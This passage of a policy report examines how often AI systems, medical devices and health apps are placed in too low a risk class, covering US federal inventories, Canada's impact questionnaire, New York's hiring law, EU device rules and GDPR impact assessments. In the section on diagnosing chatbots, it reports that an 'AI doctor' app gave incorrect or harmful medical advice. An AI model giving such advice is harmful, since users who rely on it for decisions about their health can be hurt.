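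The next round of changes came with a deadline. From 3 April 2026, agencies had to stop any high-impact use that did not meet the requirements. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done:

- The Environmental Protection Agency changed a records management system from high-impact to not high-impact. It said that it was confirming the status of its uses as part of routine verification.
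- The Department of Energy removed the label from both of its deployed high-impact uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. It did not comment.
- Veterans Affairs filled in the safeguard fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, but moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, which exempted them.

Some of these changes look like corrections. Copilot is a general office assistant, and unless staff at the laboratory were using it to make decisions about people, the original high-impact label was probably a mistake. The timing is still suspicious, because a high-impact label required little of an agency before April, and afterwards the agency had to complete the safeguards or shut the tool down. Honest reviews and attempts to avoid that work would both cluster around the deadline, so the dates alone aren't enough to tell them apart.

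Outsiders can check a classification more easily when the agency publishes its reasons. Homeland Security updated its AI inventory in July, months late, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* compared the versions. Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguard information it had already entered. Homeland Security did explain why it downgraded a visa database, calling it an advanced search function that is not a principal basis for any decision. That explanation is disputable, since officers use the database's facial recognition to detect fraud when screening visa applicants. The only upgrade was for a screening tool at the Transportation Security Administration.

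Changing a project's stage can have the same effect as changing its label. ICE moved a licence-plate tracking tool, in operation since September 2025, back to "pilot" and removed its safeguard fields. A count of labels would miss this because the tool is still labelled high-impact.

Even a correct label doesn't guarantee the safeguards. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information. AI Analytics found that agencies had given no answer about pre-deployment testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, though this overstates the problem because only fully deployed uses have to report on testing.

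### Is "a principal basis" too narrow?

Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, told FedScoop that the definition is "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, objected that high-impact AI usually informs a person who then decides, so it is hard to say whether the AI was a principal basis for the decision. In her view, some officials find the phrase "principal basis" confusing and others could use it as a loophole. She thinks it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process.

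Part of the confusion may come from misreading the memo's "a principal basis" as "the principal basis". The memo's wording allows for several, so if a manager gives equal weight to an AI score and an interview, the scoring tool would be high-impact. Under "the principal basis", it might not be. Brookings writes "the" in its summary of the memo, and an official filling in a form could easily make the same mistake.

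The best case for a narrow test comes from Adam Starr, chief information officer of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring. His *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* argues that agencies were too cautious in treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact. Hiring takes 87 days on average. Employees who try a new tool risk being accused of misuse, while the benefits go to someone else in the agency, so many do nothing. Wrongly classifying a use as high-impact therefore hurts applicants as well as officials. Friedler's broader test would also cover many uses, since even a program that only finds the right page in a file is part of the decision-making process.

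OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) treats AI output as a principal basis for a decision when it actually supplies the justification. Suppose AI picks out the lines of a résumé that bear on the minimum qualifications. If an official then reads the application, judges it against the requirements and cites the evidence, the AI output is generally not a principal basis. If the official just approves the output, it is a principal basis, regardless of the written procedure. OPM warns agencies to take particular care when the AI recommends rejecting an applicant. If the official's written reasons only repeat the AI's, the official has let the AI decide.

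This is a sensible account of when a tool matters, and stricter than many of the two-sentence explanations in the inventory. But it depends on how officials behave once the tool is in use, and the agency normally chooses the label before then. When an agency writes on a form that officials will read every application, it can't yet know whether they will still do so in the third month, with several hundred applications waiting. OPM partly anticipates this by telling agencies to revisit the label if tests or audits show that the review isn't working as documented.

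OPM also says that tools that rate and rank candidates are typically not high-impact if an official can trace each score to the agency's criteria and the applicant's answers. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US non-profit, objected in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome and still fall outside the safeguards. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the same ranking tool would be high-risk because it profiles applicants, so a US federal agency and a German employer could both classify it correctly and put it in different tiers.

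### Canada's points system

Canada tried to set risk tiers by questionnaire rather than leave the choice to officials. Since 2019, federal departments that automate administrative decisions, fully or in part, have had to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, on topics such as the system's design, its data and the type of decision. The answers produce a score that sets one of four impact levels, so officials don't have to judge whether the AI is a principal basis for a decision.

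The tool adds up the risk answers to get a raw impact score. If the mitigation answers earn at least 80% of the available points, the tool reduces that score by 15%. Level I covers results up to 25% of the maximum, Level II up to 50%, Level III up to 75%, and Level IV anything higher. A system with a raw score of 55% of the maximum would be in Level III, but with enough mitigation points its score drops to about 47%, which puts it in Level II.

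*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that a human must make the final decision at Levels III and IV, but not at the lower levels. A department can therefore avoid this requirement by describing its own safeguards well enough. The deduction is defensible if the safeguards work, but the department reports them itself before launch.

The score also depends on how the questions are weighted. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which runs the tool, sets the points for each question by its importance relative to the others, according to a review by the World Privacy Forum (2024). It has changed the scoring as it added questions, so the same system could receive different scores in different years. Adding up points can also hide one very serious feature among many harmless ones. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reports related concerns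 that Fenwick McKelvey, a Canadian communication scholar, raised when the tool was new. He was concerned that a questionnaire is a limited instrument for evaluation and that the impact score leaves room for interpretation.

Outsiders can check individual cases in the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*. One is for a machine-learning system whose file name, "EI ML workload", suggests that it handles work for Employment Insurance, the federal unemployment benefit. It scored 30 points, which put it in Level I. At that level the department need not get a peer review or notify the people affected, and the system may make decisions without direct human involvement. The department listed sorting and triage among the system's capabilities.

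Level I, the lowest, may be right if the system only distributes files among staff. But if it decides whose claim staff look at first, it affects how long people wait for money, and a reader might expect a higher level. Its mitigation score of 29 earned no deduction, so the low result comes only from the risk answers and their weights. This is one case, and no published study seems to have rescored a sample of Canadian assessments to find out how often the level is too low.

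A questionnaire also can't classify a system that nobody enters. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a critique of Canada's AI register, notes that how well impact assessments work depends on institutions' incentives and on how institutions carry out the assessments. Research Money reported that in the tool's early days departments had published only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. Since 2023, departments have had to publish the assessment before a system launches.

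### New York City's hiring law

New York City went further than either government in leaving the decision to the user. Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit, publish a summary and notify candidates. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rules narrow this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other evidence. This test is close to "the principal basis", and each employer decides whether its own tool meets it.

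Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3%). These figures measure visible compliance, and the number of employers the law covers is unknown. An employer with no audit report might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law does not cover its tool, or might be ignoring the law. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether a missing report is lawful.

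*Enforcement of Local Law 144* (2025), an audit by the New York State Comptroller, examined how New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforced the law. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors' findings are a weak reference standard because they are not legal rulings, but a few borderline cases could not explain a gap this large.

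The department relied mainly on complaints to find violations but received only two in two years. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's information line about hiring tools never reached the right department. Candidates are also unlikely to complain about a tool they don't know about, and an employer that wrongly decides it is outside the law has no reason to tell them. That employer also leaves no record of its decision for an auditor to check, whereas a federal official who waives a label on a presumed use has to write down why.

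## How often do risky medical devices and software enter in too low a class?

Regulators were sorting medical devices by risk long before anyone drafted an AI law, so researchers have had more time to look for products in the wrong class. Nobody seems to have published a miss rate for a whole market, but one expert panel judged 69 popular health apps on sale in the EU and thought that 27 could belong in a class that requires an outside check. Of those 27, 23 had no device marking. The experts often disagreed with one another, so the figure of 27 needs careful interpretation.

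### What each class sets off

EU law divides medical devices into four classes, from I (low risk) through IIa and IIb to III (high risk), according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The manufacturer works out the class from the device's intended purpose and inherent risks. According to *Medical Device Apps*, an introduction for developers, the manufacturer of a class I device compiles the technical documentation and declares conformity itself, while from class IIa upwards it needs a certified quality system and must apply to a notified body. Notified bodies are the 51 organisations that EU countries have designated to assess devices.

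The United States has three classes of medical device. The FDA assigns each type of device to a class, and a manufacturer looks for the type that fits its product.

| Class | Usual step before sale |
|---|---|
| EU class I | The manufacturer declares conformity itself |
| EU classes IIa, IIb and III | A notified body assesses the manufacturer and the device |
| US class I | No FDA review |
| US class II | 510(k) clearance: the manufacturer shows that the device is similar to one already on sale |
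| US class III | Premarket approval: the FDA requires clinical testing and inspections |

In the EU, a notified body can tell an applicant that its class IIb device belongs in class III, but it never sees a product whose manufacturer chose class I. The AI Act's product route to its high-risk tier depends on the same outside check, so wrongly choosing class I can also keep AI software out of that tier. The FDA gives companies less say over the class, but in both the EU and the US, a company decides whether its product is a medical device. A company that concludes its app is for wellness doesn't have to ask anyone to confirm this.

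### One symptom checker, several classes

Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which took effect in May 2021, sets the class of most medical software. *Will the EU Medical Device Regulation help to improve the safety and performance of medical AI devices?* reproduces its text and points out that the class depends on the use the manufacturer intends, whatever the technology. In outline:

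- Software is class IIa if it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment.
- It is class IIb if such a decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, or an operation.
- It is class III if such a decision could cause death or irreversible deterioration.
- Software that monitors the body is class IIa, or IIb if it tracks vital signs whose changes could put the patient in immediate danger.
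- All other software is class I.

The Medical Device Coordination Group, in which national regulators sit under the Commission's chairmanship, turned the first three points into a grid. *The Italian landscape of digital therapeutics in a European context* reprints it:

| The patient's condition | Software treats or diagnoses | Software drives care | Software informs care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | III | IIb | IIa |
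| Serious | IIb | IIa | IIa |
| Not serious | IIa | IIa | IIa |

Class I does not appear in the grid. The guidance's only example of class I software is an app that calculates fertile days for people trying to conceive.

Take an app that asks about symptoms and replies with text. Its maker could describe it in several ways:

- **"Look up any illness."** The app only searches a library and does nothing with the user's own data, so it is probably not a medical device.
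- **"Learn what might be behind your chest pain before you see your doctor."** The app informs care in a critical condition, which is class IIa.
- **"Find out whether your chest pain needs an ambulance."** The app drives care in a critical condition, which is class IIb.
- **"Our app diagnoses heart attacks."** This is class III.

The last three apps could run on identical code. The class of the second is also open to dispute, because Rule 11 depends on what a decision may cause. Someone who reads that chest pain is usually muscular and stays at home may die, which points to class III. The grid leads to IIa because the app only informs. A lawyer could defend either class, but the practical difference is smaller than it looks, since a notified body would examine the app in both cases. The choice between the first description and the other three matters most.

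### The proposal to lower some classes

The Commission proposed a revision of the regulation on 16 December 2025. It argues that several requirements are disproportionate to the risks, that certification takes an unpredictable time, and that small manufacturers may withdraw useful devices because of the cost. The law firm Baker McKenzie's *The EU's 2025 proposal to simplify the medical and in vitro diagnostic devices regulations* (2025) lists software and reusable surgical instruments among the products that would move to lower classes. The main benefit to manufacturers is that devices moving to class I would no longer need a notified body. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that a Commission official said the new Rule 11 should match the class to the clinical risk and avoid putting software in a higher class than necessary.

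The revision isn't law yet. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a June progress report, records broad support among member states, though several were cautious about the combined effect of the simplifications. The European Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026 (Pharmazeutische Zeitung, *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*), keeping most of the Commission's text (RAPS, *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*). The full Parliament aims to vote early in 2027.

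TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection companies, warned on the day of the committee's vote that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members work as notified bodies and would lose business, but the concern is reasonable. COCIR, which represents manufacturers, criticizes several key terms in the new rule in *Targeted revision of EU MDR Rule 11 for medical device software*. According to the Council's report, the Commission carried out no impact assessment because it considered that the law's main features would stay the same. An assessment could have estimated how much software would move into class I and how often manufacturers would put it there wrongly.

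The change could also make it harder to find software placed in too low a class. Hardly any medical software now qualifies for class I, so a regulator who comes across a class I diagnostic app has good reason to check its file. If class I becomes common for software, the class alone will no longer be a reason for suspicion, and the regulator will have to read each app's claims to find those that belong in a higher class.

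### Popular health apps without the required approval

The panel mentioned at the start comes from Freyer, Wrona and colleagues (2024), *The regulatory status of health apps that employ gamification*. In July 2023 they collected the top 50 free and top 50 paid apps in the "Medical" and "Health & Fitness" sections of Apple's and Google's stores, for the EU's five most populous countries. This gave 1,674 entries, or 863 apps after they removed duplicates and dead links. They kept only health apps that use game elements such as points or badges, and excluded apps that only act as the display for a sensor or another device. Regulatory experts then voted on the legal status of each of the remaining 69 apps.

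| The panel's view | Apps | With device approval |
|---|---|---|
| Not a medical device | 32 | 0 |
| Possibly a medical device | 10 | 0 |
| Medical device | 27 | 7 |
| All | 69 | 7 |

Freyer and colleagues' headline figure of 31 out of 69 apps (45%) includes 30 that were or might be medical devices but had no approval. The other app was approved, but its maker had placed it in class I under the older directive, and the panel thought it belonged in class IIa under the current regulation. It is a doubtful case of misclassification because the transition period for older devices lasts until the end of 2028.

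The relevant group for a screen's miss rate is the 27 apps that the panel thought could be class IIa or higher. These are not the same 27 as in the table, since some devices are class I and some possible devices would be class IIa. If the panel was right about all 27, the miss rate was 85%, because 23 of them had no marking.

The votes give reason for caution, because in 16 of the 27 cases at least one expert thought that the app wasn't a medical device. In eight of those, the panel split evenly between "not a device" and class IIa. The other 11 apps received only votes for class IIa or above. Of the 27 apps, 23 had no marking, and at most 16 of those were disputed, so at least seven of the 11 undisputed apps had no marking. Even counting only the undisputed apps, most of those that needed an outside check had not had one.

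The makers of these apps had mostly sold them as though device law did not apply, rather than choosing class I over class IIa. Among the apps that the panel considered devices or possible devices, all ten in "Health & Fitness" lacked approval, compared with 20 of the 27 in "Medical". The study can't distinguish makers who misread the rule from those who ignored it. An AI provider can likewise wrongly treat its system as outside Annex III.

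It also covers a narrow group of products. Game elements are more common in consumer apps than in hospital software, whose buyers are more likely to ask for a certificate. Most or all of the symptom checkers had the right status, but few or none of the apps for managing heart health, the largest group, did. With so few apps of each type, these differences may not hold in a larger sample.

Other surveys are consistent with this but provide weaker evidence. *A scoping review on using real-world data to evaluate the effectiveness of mHealth applications* covered 61 health apps that researchers had studied. It judged from their descriptions that 48 met the EU's definition of a medical device, but could confirm the regulatory status of only 16. None of the studies in the review reported a device class. Apps whose status was unconfirmed may still have had approval, so these figures don't give a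 miss rate. *Can Apple and Google continue as health app gatekeepers as well as distributors and developers?* explains that misses can't simply be counted because public app store data don't show which apps are registered as devices or which should be.

### How far experts agree on the class

Freyer and colleagues used Fleiss' kappa, which has the same scale as Krippendorff's alpha, to measure agreement within their panel. Kappa was 0.40 on whether an app was a medical device, 0.37 on whether it complied with the law and 0.33 on its class. They call this agreement "fair", using a common set of labels, but all three values are far below Krippendorff's minimum of 0.67.

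Hauer and colleagues' three raters, who sorted AI projects into the AI Act's tiers, agreed somewhat better. Comparing the two results is risky because the cases differ, and popular health apps probably include an unusual number of borderline ones. Still, specialists in an established field of law agreed no better than people applying a draft AI law.

Freyer and colleagues suspect three causes of the disagreement: the experts' different perspectives, ambiguous rules, and new kinds of software that the rules' drafters did not foresee. National authorities also disagree with one another. Some have refused to register any app as class I, while others accept such registrations. The same app could therefore be rejected in one member state and accepted in another, which leaves no single ruling to use as the reference standard.

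Notified bodies would be the natural group to test next, since they see hundreds of devices and their opinion matters before a device is sold. No published study seems to have given several of them the same devices to classify. The Commission complains of "diverging practices across the EU" in certification, but the complaint covers the whole procedure, not just classification.

A US expert classified 63 of the same apps under American rules, and the result was very different:

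| | EU panel | US expert |
|---|---|---|
| Apps assessed | 69 | 63 |
| Devices or possible devices | 37 (54%) | 51 (81%) |
| On sale without, or possibly without, the required approval | 31 (45%) | 7 (11%) |

More of the apps counted as devices in the United States, but far fewer were breaking the rules. Most would be in class I, where the company can usually declare for itself that it needs no clearance, or among the devices for which the FDA chooses not to enforce the requirements. Only one expert did the US assessment, so we don't know whether a second would have agreed. Still, the comparison shows that the number of misses depends strongly on where lawmakers draw the line, since the same unreviewed app may be a miss in Germany and lawful in the United States while posing the same risk to its user.

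### Serious recalls by approval route

Another approach is to start from devices that went wrong and look up how they reached the market. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical device recalls and the FDA approval process*, did this for the FDA's list of high-risk recalls from 2005 to 2009, which covers defects that the FDA considered potentially life-threatening or likely to cause serious permanent harm. According to *Study on Medical Device Recalls Released*, a summary from the National Research Center for Women & Families, where Zuckerman and Brown worked, 71% of the 113 recalls involved devices cleared through the 510(k) route and 19% involved devices that had been through premarket approval. The rest involved devices that reached the market in other ways.

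About 80 devices with potentially deadly defects entered through the 510(k) route, which the FDA intends for low- and moderate-risk devices. That count holds regardless of the statistics below, but the percentages are misleading as a comparison with premarket approval because they don't account for how many devices use each route. They therefore don't show that premarket approval would have stopped these devices.

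According to HMP Global Learning Network's *FDA Review Process and Recalls*, the FDA reviewed only about 1% of devices through premarket approval, but those devices accounted for 19% of serious recalls. Devices that took the 510(k) route accounted for 71%. If a third of all devices took that route, they would account for about two percentage points of the recalls for every 1% of devices, and a device with premarket approval would be about nine times as likely as a 510(k) device to have a serious recall. If more than a third took the 510(k) route, the ratio would be higher.

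The FDA reserves premarket approval for the riskiest products, such as certain implants, where a fault is more likely to be life-threatening. That group would probably have more serious recalls per device even if the FDA had put every device in the right class and reviewed it well, so a higher rate doesn't make premarket approval the weaker check.

Recalls also have causes unrelated to class. Maisel (2011), in *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*, describes a recall as a response to a problem with a device that violates FDA law. The problem could be a contaminated batch or a wrong label on a correctly classified device. And a risky device placed in too low a class may never be recalled.

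Someone would have to reread the files of the 80 or so 510(k) devices to find which ones met the criteria for class III when the FDA cleared them. Some probably did, and only those count as misclassified. Others will have been correctly classified but badly designed or made, and some will have belonged to a type of device that the FDA had put in too low a class. The published percentages don't separate these three groups.

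### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

Recent studies of AI devices offer even less basis for comparing regulatory routes, because almost all of these devices took the same one. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found that 43 of 903 devices (4.8%) had been recalled by August 2024. Most devices had 510(k) clearance, whether or not they had been recalled.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty of them (6.3%) had a total of 182 recalls, most often because of diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6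 to 4.7). Lee and colleagues suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures of AI because it does not require tests on patients before sale.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, returned to the 903 devices and looked at the evidence behind each one:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
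|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| None | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Information missing | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

The raw recall rate was three times as high for devices without a study as for those with one, but most of that difference disappeared once Ren and colleagues adjusted for other device features. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlap almost entirely. Recalls were much more clearly associated with whether software was built into hardware, with a rate of 12.1% for built-in software and 2.1% for standalone software.

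Ren and colleagues' model may understate the value of clinical studies because it also adjusts for problems that users and manufacturers reported after launch. If a study would have caught a fault before sale, the later report of that fault is a step between the missing study and the recall, so adjusting for it removes some of the effect. But good companies may be more likely to run studies, which would exaggerate the effect in the raw figures.

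Users and manufacturers of recalled devices most often reported that people did not use the software as the manufacturer expected. A class based on intended purpose can't reflect that in advance. Lee and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. They suggest that investors may push for early launches. Larger companies may also sell more units and monitor them more closely, so some of their recalls may be a sign that follow-up works.

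These studies show how devices perform after entering the class II route, which helps in judging whether that route's requirements are strict enough. They can't show how many AI products should have been in a higher class. They also leave out every product whose maker never applied to the FDA, because they start from the FDA's list of authorised devices. An EU version of the same research would have missed the unmarked apps in Freyer and colleagues' study.

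### Chatbots that give diagnoses

One of those apps was a GPT-4 chatbot that called itself an "AI doctor" and offered advice about specific diseases, alongside a disclaimer that it was only for general health information. Users paid for messages with an in-app currency, earned by logging in every day or watching advertisements, so a conversation about symptoms could break off when the credits ran out. The chatbot gave incorrect or harmful advice when Freyer and colleagues tested it. The panel's votes ranged from class IIa to class III, and the US expert put it in class II, but it was on sale without the approval required in either place.

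That is an ordinary misclassification, because the maker advertised a medical purpose and a disclaimer elsewhere in the app did not cancel that purpose. General-purpose assistants are harder to classify. A person can describe the same chest pain to an assistant sold for writing and research and get a similar answer. Under device law that assistant is probably not a medical device, since its maker claims no medical purpose, so the lack of review results from a gap in the rule. The Commission's draft guidelines on the AI Act are stricter with general assistants.

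A general assistant that asks follow-up questions and names a likely cause is doing what Rule 11 describes, and the user may rely on it as much as on a certified symptom checker. Device law treats the two differently because of what their makers say about them. The makers of general assistants have a fair argument that people also look up symptoms in search engines and library books, and that a rule covering every source of medical information would be unworkable.

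Since 2016, US law has exempted some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device. The software must advise health professionals, let them review the basis of its recommendations, and not analyse medical images. Software that gives patients a diagnosis doesn't qualify. The FDA's 2022 guidance generally treated software as a device if it offered a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. In January 2026 the FDA loosened that guidance, and it no longer intends to enforce device requirements for such software if only one recommendation makes clinical sense and the software meets the other conditions.

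The main argument for the exemption is that doctors can, in principle, catch a bad recommendation. But busy professionals may not really review what the software tells them, which is also a weakness of the "principal basis" test for federal AI.

The FDA changed its guidance on wellness products at the same time, reversing a recent decision. In July 2025 it had sent a warning letter to Whoop, which makes fitness bands, about a feature that estimates blood pressure. Whoop considered this a wellness feature, but the FDA said that estimating blood pressure is inherently tied to diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a device that needed clearance. Under the January 2026 guidance, a band that estimates blood pressure without piercing the skin can count as a wellness product if the company makes no medical claims and meets certain other conditions. A survey of uncleared wearables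 would probably have found fewer violations after that change, even if the bands themselves had stayed the same.

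## How often does privacy screening miss projects that need a full assessment?

Since May 2018, six years before the AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for any use of personal data that is likely to put people at high risk. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, called the controller, screens each project itself to decide whether it meets that test. This screening applies to any AI project that handles personal data, whatever its tier under the AI Act.

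Nobody seems to have published the share of "no DPIA needed" answers that are wrong. The nearest figures come from Dutch government auditors, who counted risk assessments that organisations had not carried out. An assessment may be missing because nobody screened the project, because the screening gave the wrong answer, or because nobody acted on the right one. Better screening questions would help only in the second case.

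### What triggers a DPIA

In a DPIA, the controller describes what it will do with the data, judges whether this is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks to people and sets out measures to reduce them. It has to do so before the processing starts. Article 35 gives three examples of processing that always needs one:

- systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people, including profiling, that leads to decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
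- large-scale use of sensitive data, such as health records, or of criminal records
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of public places

Unlike Annex III, this list is not exhaustive, so a controller whose project matches none of the three examples still has to ask whether the project is risky. Skipping a required DPIA can bring a company a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

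National privacy regulators made the question more concrete in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA)* (2017). (The European Data Protection Board, or EDPB, has since replaced the Working Party.) They listed nine criteria:

1. evaluating or scoring people
2. automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects
3. systematic monitoring
4. sensitive or highly personal data
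5. large scale
6. matching or combining datasets in ways people would not expect
7. data about vulnerable people
8. innovative use of technology
9. processing that stops people from exercising a right or using a service or contract

The Working Party says that, in most cases, a project that meets two criteria needs a DPIA. A controller may decide that one criterion is enough, or that a project meeting several is still not high-risk, but in the second case it should document its reasons and record the views of its data protection officer. If the answer is unclear, the Working Party recommends doing the DPIA anyway. It also tells controllers to count the criteria "regardless of the measures which the controller envisages to adopt", so promised safeguards don't reduce the count. Canada's impact questionnaire, by contrast, lets a department lower its score by describing its own mitigation.

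The guidelines include nine worked examples, six of which probably need a DPIA and three of which don't. Counting the criteria listed for each shows what different thresholds would do:

| Criteria needed to trigger a DPIA | Caught, of the 6 that need one | False alarms, of the 3 that don't |
|---|---|---|
| One | 6 | 3 |
| Two | 6 | 1 |
| Three | 4 | 0 |

The regulators wrote the examples to illustrate the two-criteria rule, so the rule's good result on them is not independent evidence. The one false alarm is a doctor or lawyer working alone, who meets two criteria because the files contain sensitive data about vulnerable people. The GDPR's preamble deals with such small practices separately, and the regulators followed it instead of their own rule. If one criterion were enough to require a DPIA, an online magazine would need one for its daily newsletter, while if three were needed, companies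 could monitor their employees' internet use without one.

That last example meets exactly two criteria, systematic monitoring and vulnerable people. The Working Party lists employees as vulnerable because they can't easily object to what an employer does with their data. A manager may not think of colleagues that way, and would then count only one criterion. As with "safety component" in the AI Act, someone who reads "vulnerable" in its everyday sense can miss a risky project.

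### Scoring tenants from bank data

Suppose a letting agency buys an AI tool that reads three months of an applicant's bank transactions and predicts, from 0 to 100, how reliably that person will pay the rent. The agency handles several thousand applications a year. Its system rejects anyone who scores below 50, and no staff look at those applications.

| Criterion | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
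| Evaluation or scoring | Yes | The tool predicts reliability from people's finances |
| Automated decision | Yes | Low scorers lose the flat automatically |
| Systematic monitoring | Probably not | The tool reads the transactions once |
| Sensitive or highly personal data | Yes | Financial data count if criminals could use them for payment fraud |
| Large scale | Arguable | The GDPR sets no number |
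| Matching datasets | Arguable | Applicants may not expect this use of their bank records |
| Vulnerable people | Arguable | Applicants have little power to refuse |
| Innovative technology | Arguable | AI scoring of transactions is fairly new |
| Blocks a service or contract | Yes | The score decides who can rent |

The agency meets at least four criteria and perhaps eight, so it needs a DPIA. It would need one regardless of the count, because automated evaluation that leads to serious decisions is the first example in Article 35.

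If a member of staff starts approving the rejections, the agency might answer "no" on automated decisions, which leaves three criteria. Even if the agency also convinced itself that a second criterion didn't apply, the remaining two would still reach the threshold.

The nine answers aren't independent, though, because they all rely on the same description of the tool. Suppose the agency writes that the same software "summarises income for the agent, who decides". If nobody questions that description, the tool doesn't count as scoring people, making decisions or stopping anyone from renting, so three of the four clear answers change. If the agency also resolves each arguable criterion in its own favour, only the highly personal data criterion is met, and the two-criteria rule no longer calls for a DPIA.

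A threshold of one would still flag the agency's tool, since the agency can hardly deny that the tool reads bank records. But it would also flag an online shop that advertises vintage car parts to people who have looked at them, another of the three harmless examples in the guidelines. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many such projects an organisation has and how long each DPIA takes.

The vendor may offer the agency a DPIA of its own. The Working Party accepts that this can inform the agency's assessment, but the agency must still assess its own use. The vendor doesn't know where the agency set the cut-off or what happens to people below it.

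### National lists and the plan for a single one

Each national data protection authority must publish a list of processing that requires a DPIA, and may publish a second list of processing that does not. According to PANELFIT's *In what cases must I carry out a DPIA?*, many authorities have also written more specific guidance in their own language about national concerns. A company that operates in several countries may therefore have to check the same project against several lists.

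A controller whose project matches an entry on a list doesn't have to judge the nine criteria. A match on the "required" list can only add DPIAs, but an exempt-list entry that is too broad, or that a hurried team reads too broadly, will let risky projects through. If an exempt list included "managing tenancy contracts", our letting agency would be tempted to stop screening there. The Working Party anticipated this and limited the exemption to processing that falls strictly within the listed procedure.

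In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the national lists of processing that needs a DPIA with a single EU list. The proposal is in a part of the Digital Omnibus package that is separate from the AI amendment adopted in July 2026. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a note to member states from the Council's presidency, describes this as a change from 27 lists to one. The proposal would also require a list of exempt processing, which is now optional.

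The law firm Addleshaw Goddard reports that in a joint opinion, the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor supported the common lists but were concerned about letting the Commission modify them. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* also describes them as wanting the EDPB to be in charge.

A single EU list would help companies that now get different answers in different countries. Its effect on missed projects depends on the wording of the exemptions, which haven't been written yet. A broad exemption in an EU list would mislead controllers in all 27 countries, rather than in just one as with a national list. The Council's presidency acknowledges that the proposal was harder to examine because there was no impact assessment for the whole of it.

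The proposal would also attach more consequences to a "low" answer. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, would let a controller leave out some of the information it must now give people if the processing is not high-risk under Article 35 and those people probably know the details already. This would apply only to simple, direct relationships, such as a craftsman's with a client, and not to employment. The draft would also require organisations to report a data breach to the regulator only if the breach is likely to cause a high risk. An organisation that underestimates a breach's risk would still have to record the breach, but the regulator would no longer receive a notice that might prompt it to check.

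None of this is law. Member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks can begin only once the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, for the privacy professionals' association IAPP). Two weeks before the member states agreed, the Parliament's groups were still far apart (Ströbele Romero, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, 2026).

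The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’)* (2026) has boxes for recording why a team is doing a DPIA, including all nine criteria. The EDPB's *Enhancing compliance and consistency* (2026) explains that national authorities will either adopt the template as their only standard or align their own forms with it. This should make it easier to compare DPIAs and see which criteria most often trigger them. But a team opens the template only after it has decided to do a DPIA, so completed templates will hold no information about projects that a team wrongly screened out.

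### Missing assessments in the Dutch government

In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 public organisations about their AI. The court's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) reports that they listed 433 systems they were using or had used, and classified most of them as minimal-risk under the AI Act. The full report in Dutch, Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid*, adds that the organisations had made no risk assessment for more than half of the systems, including a third of those they rated high-risk.

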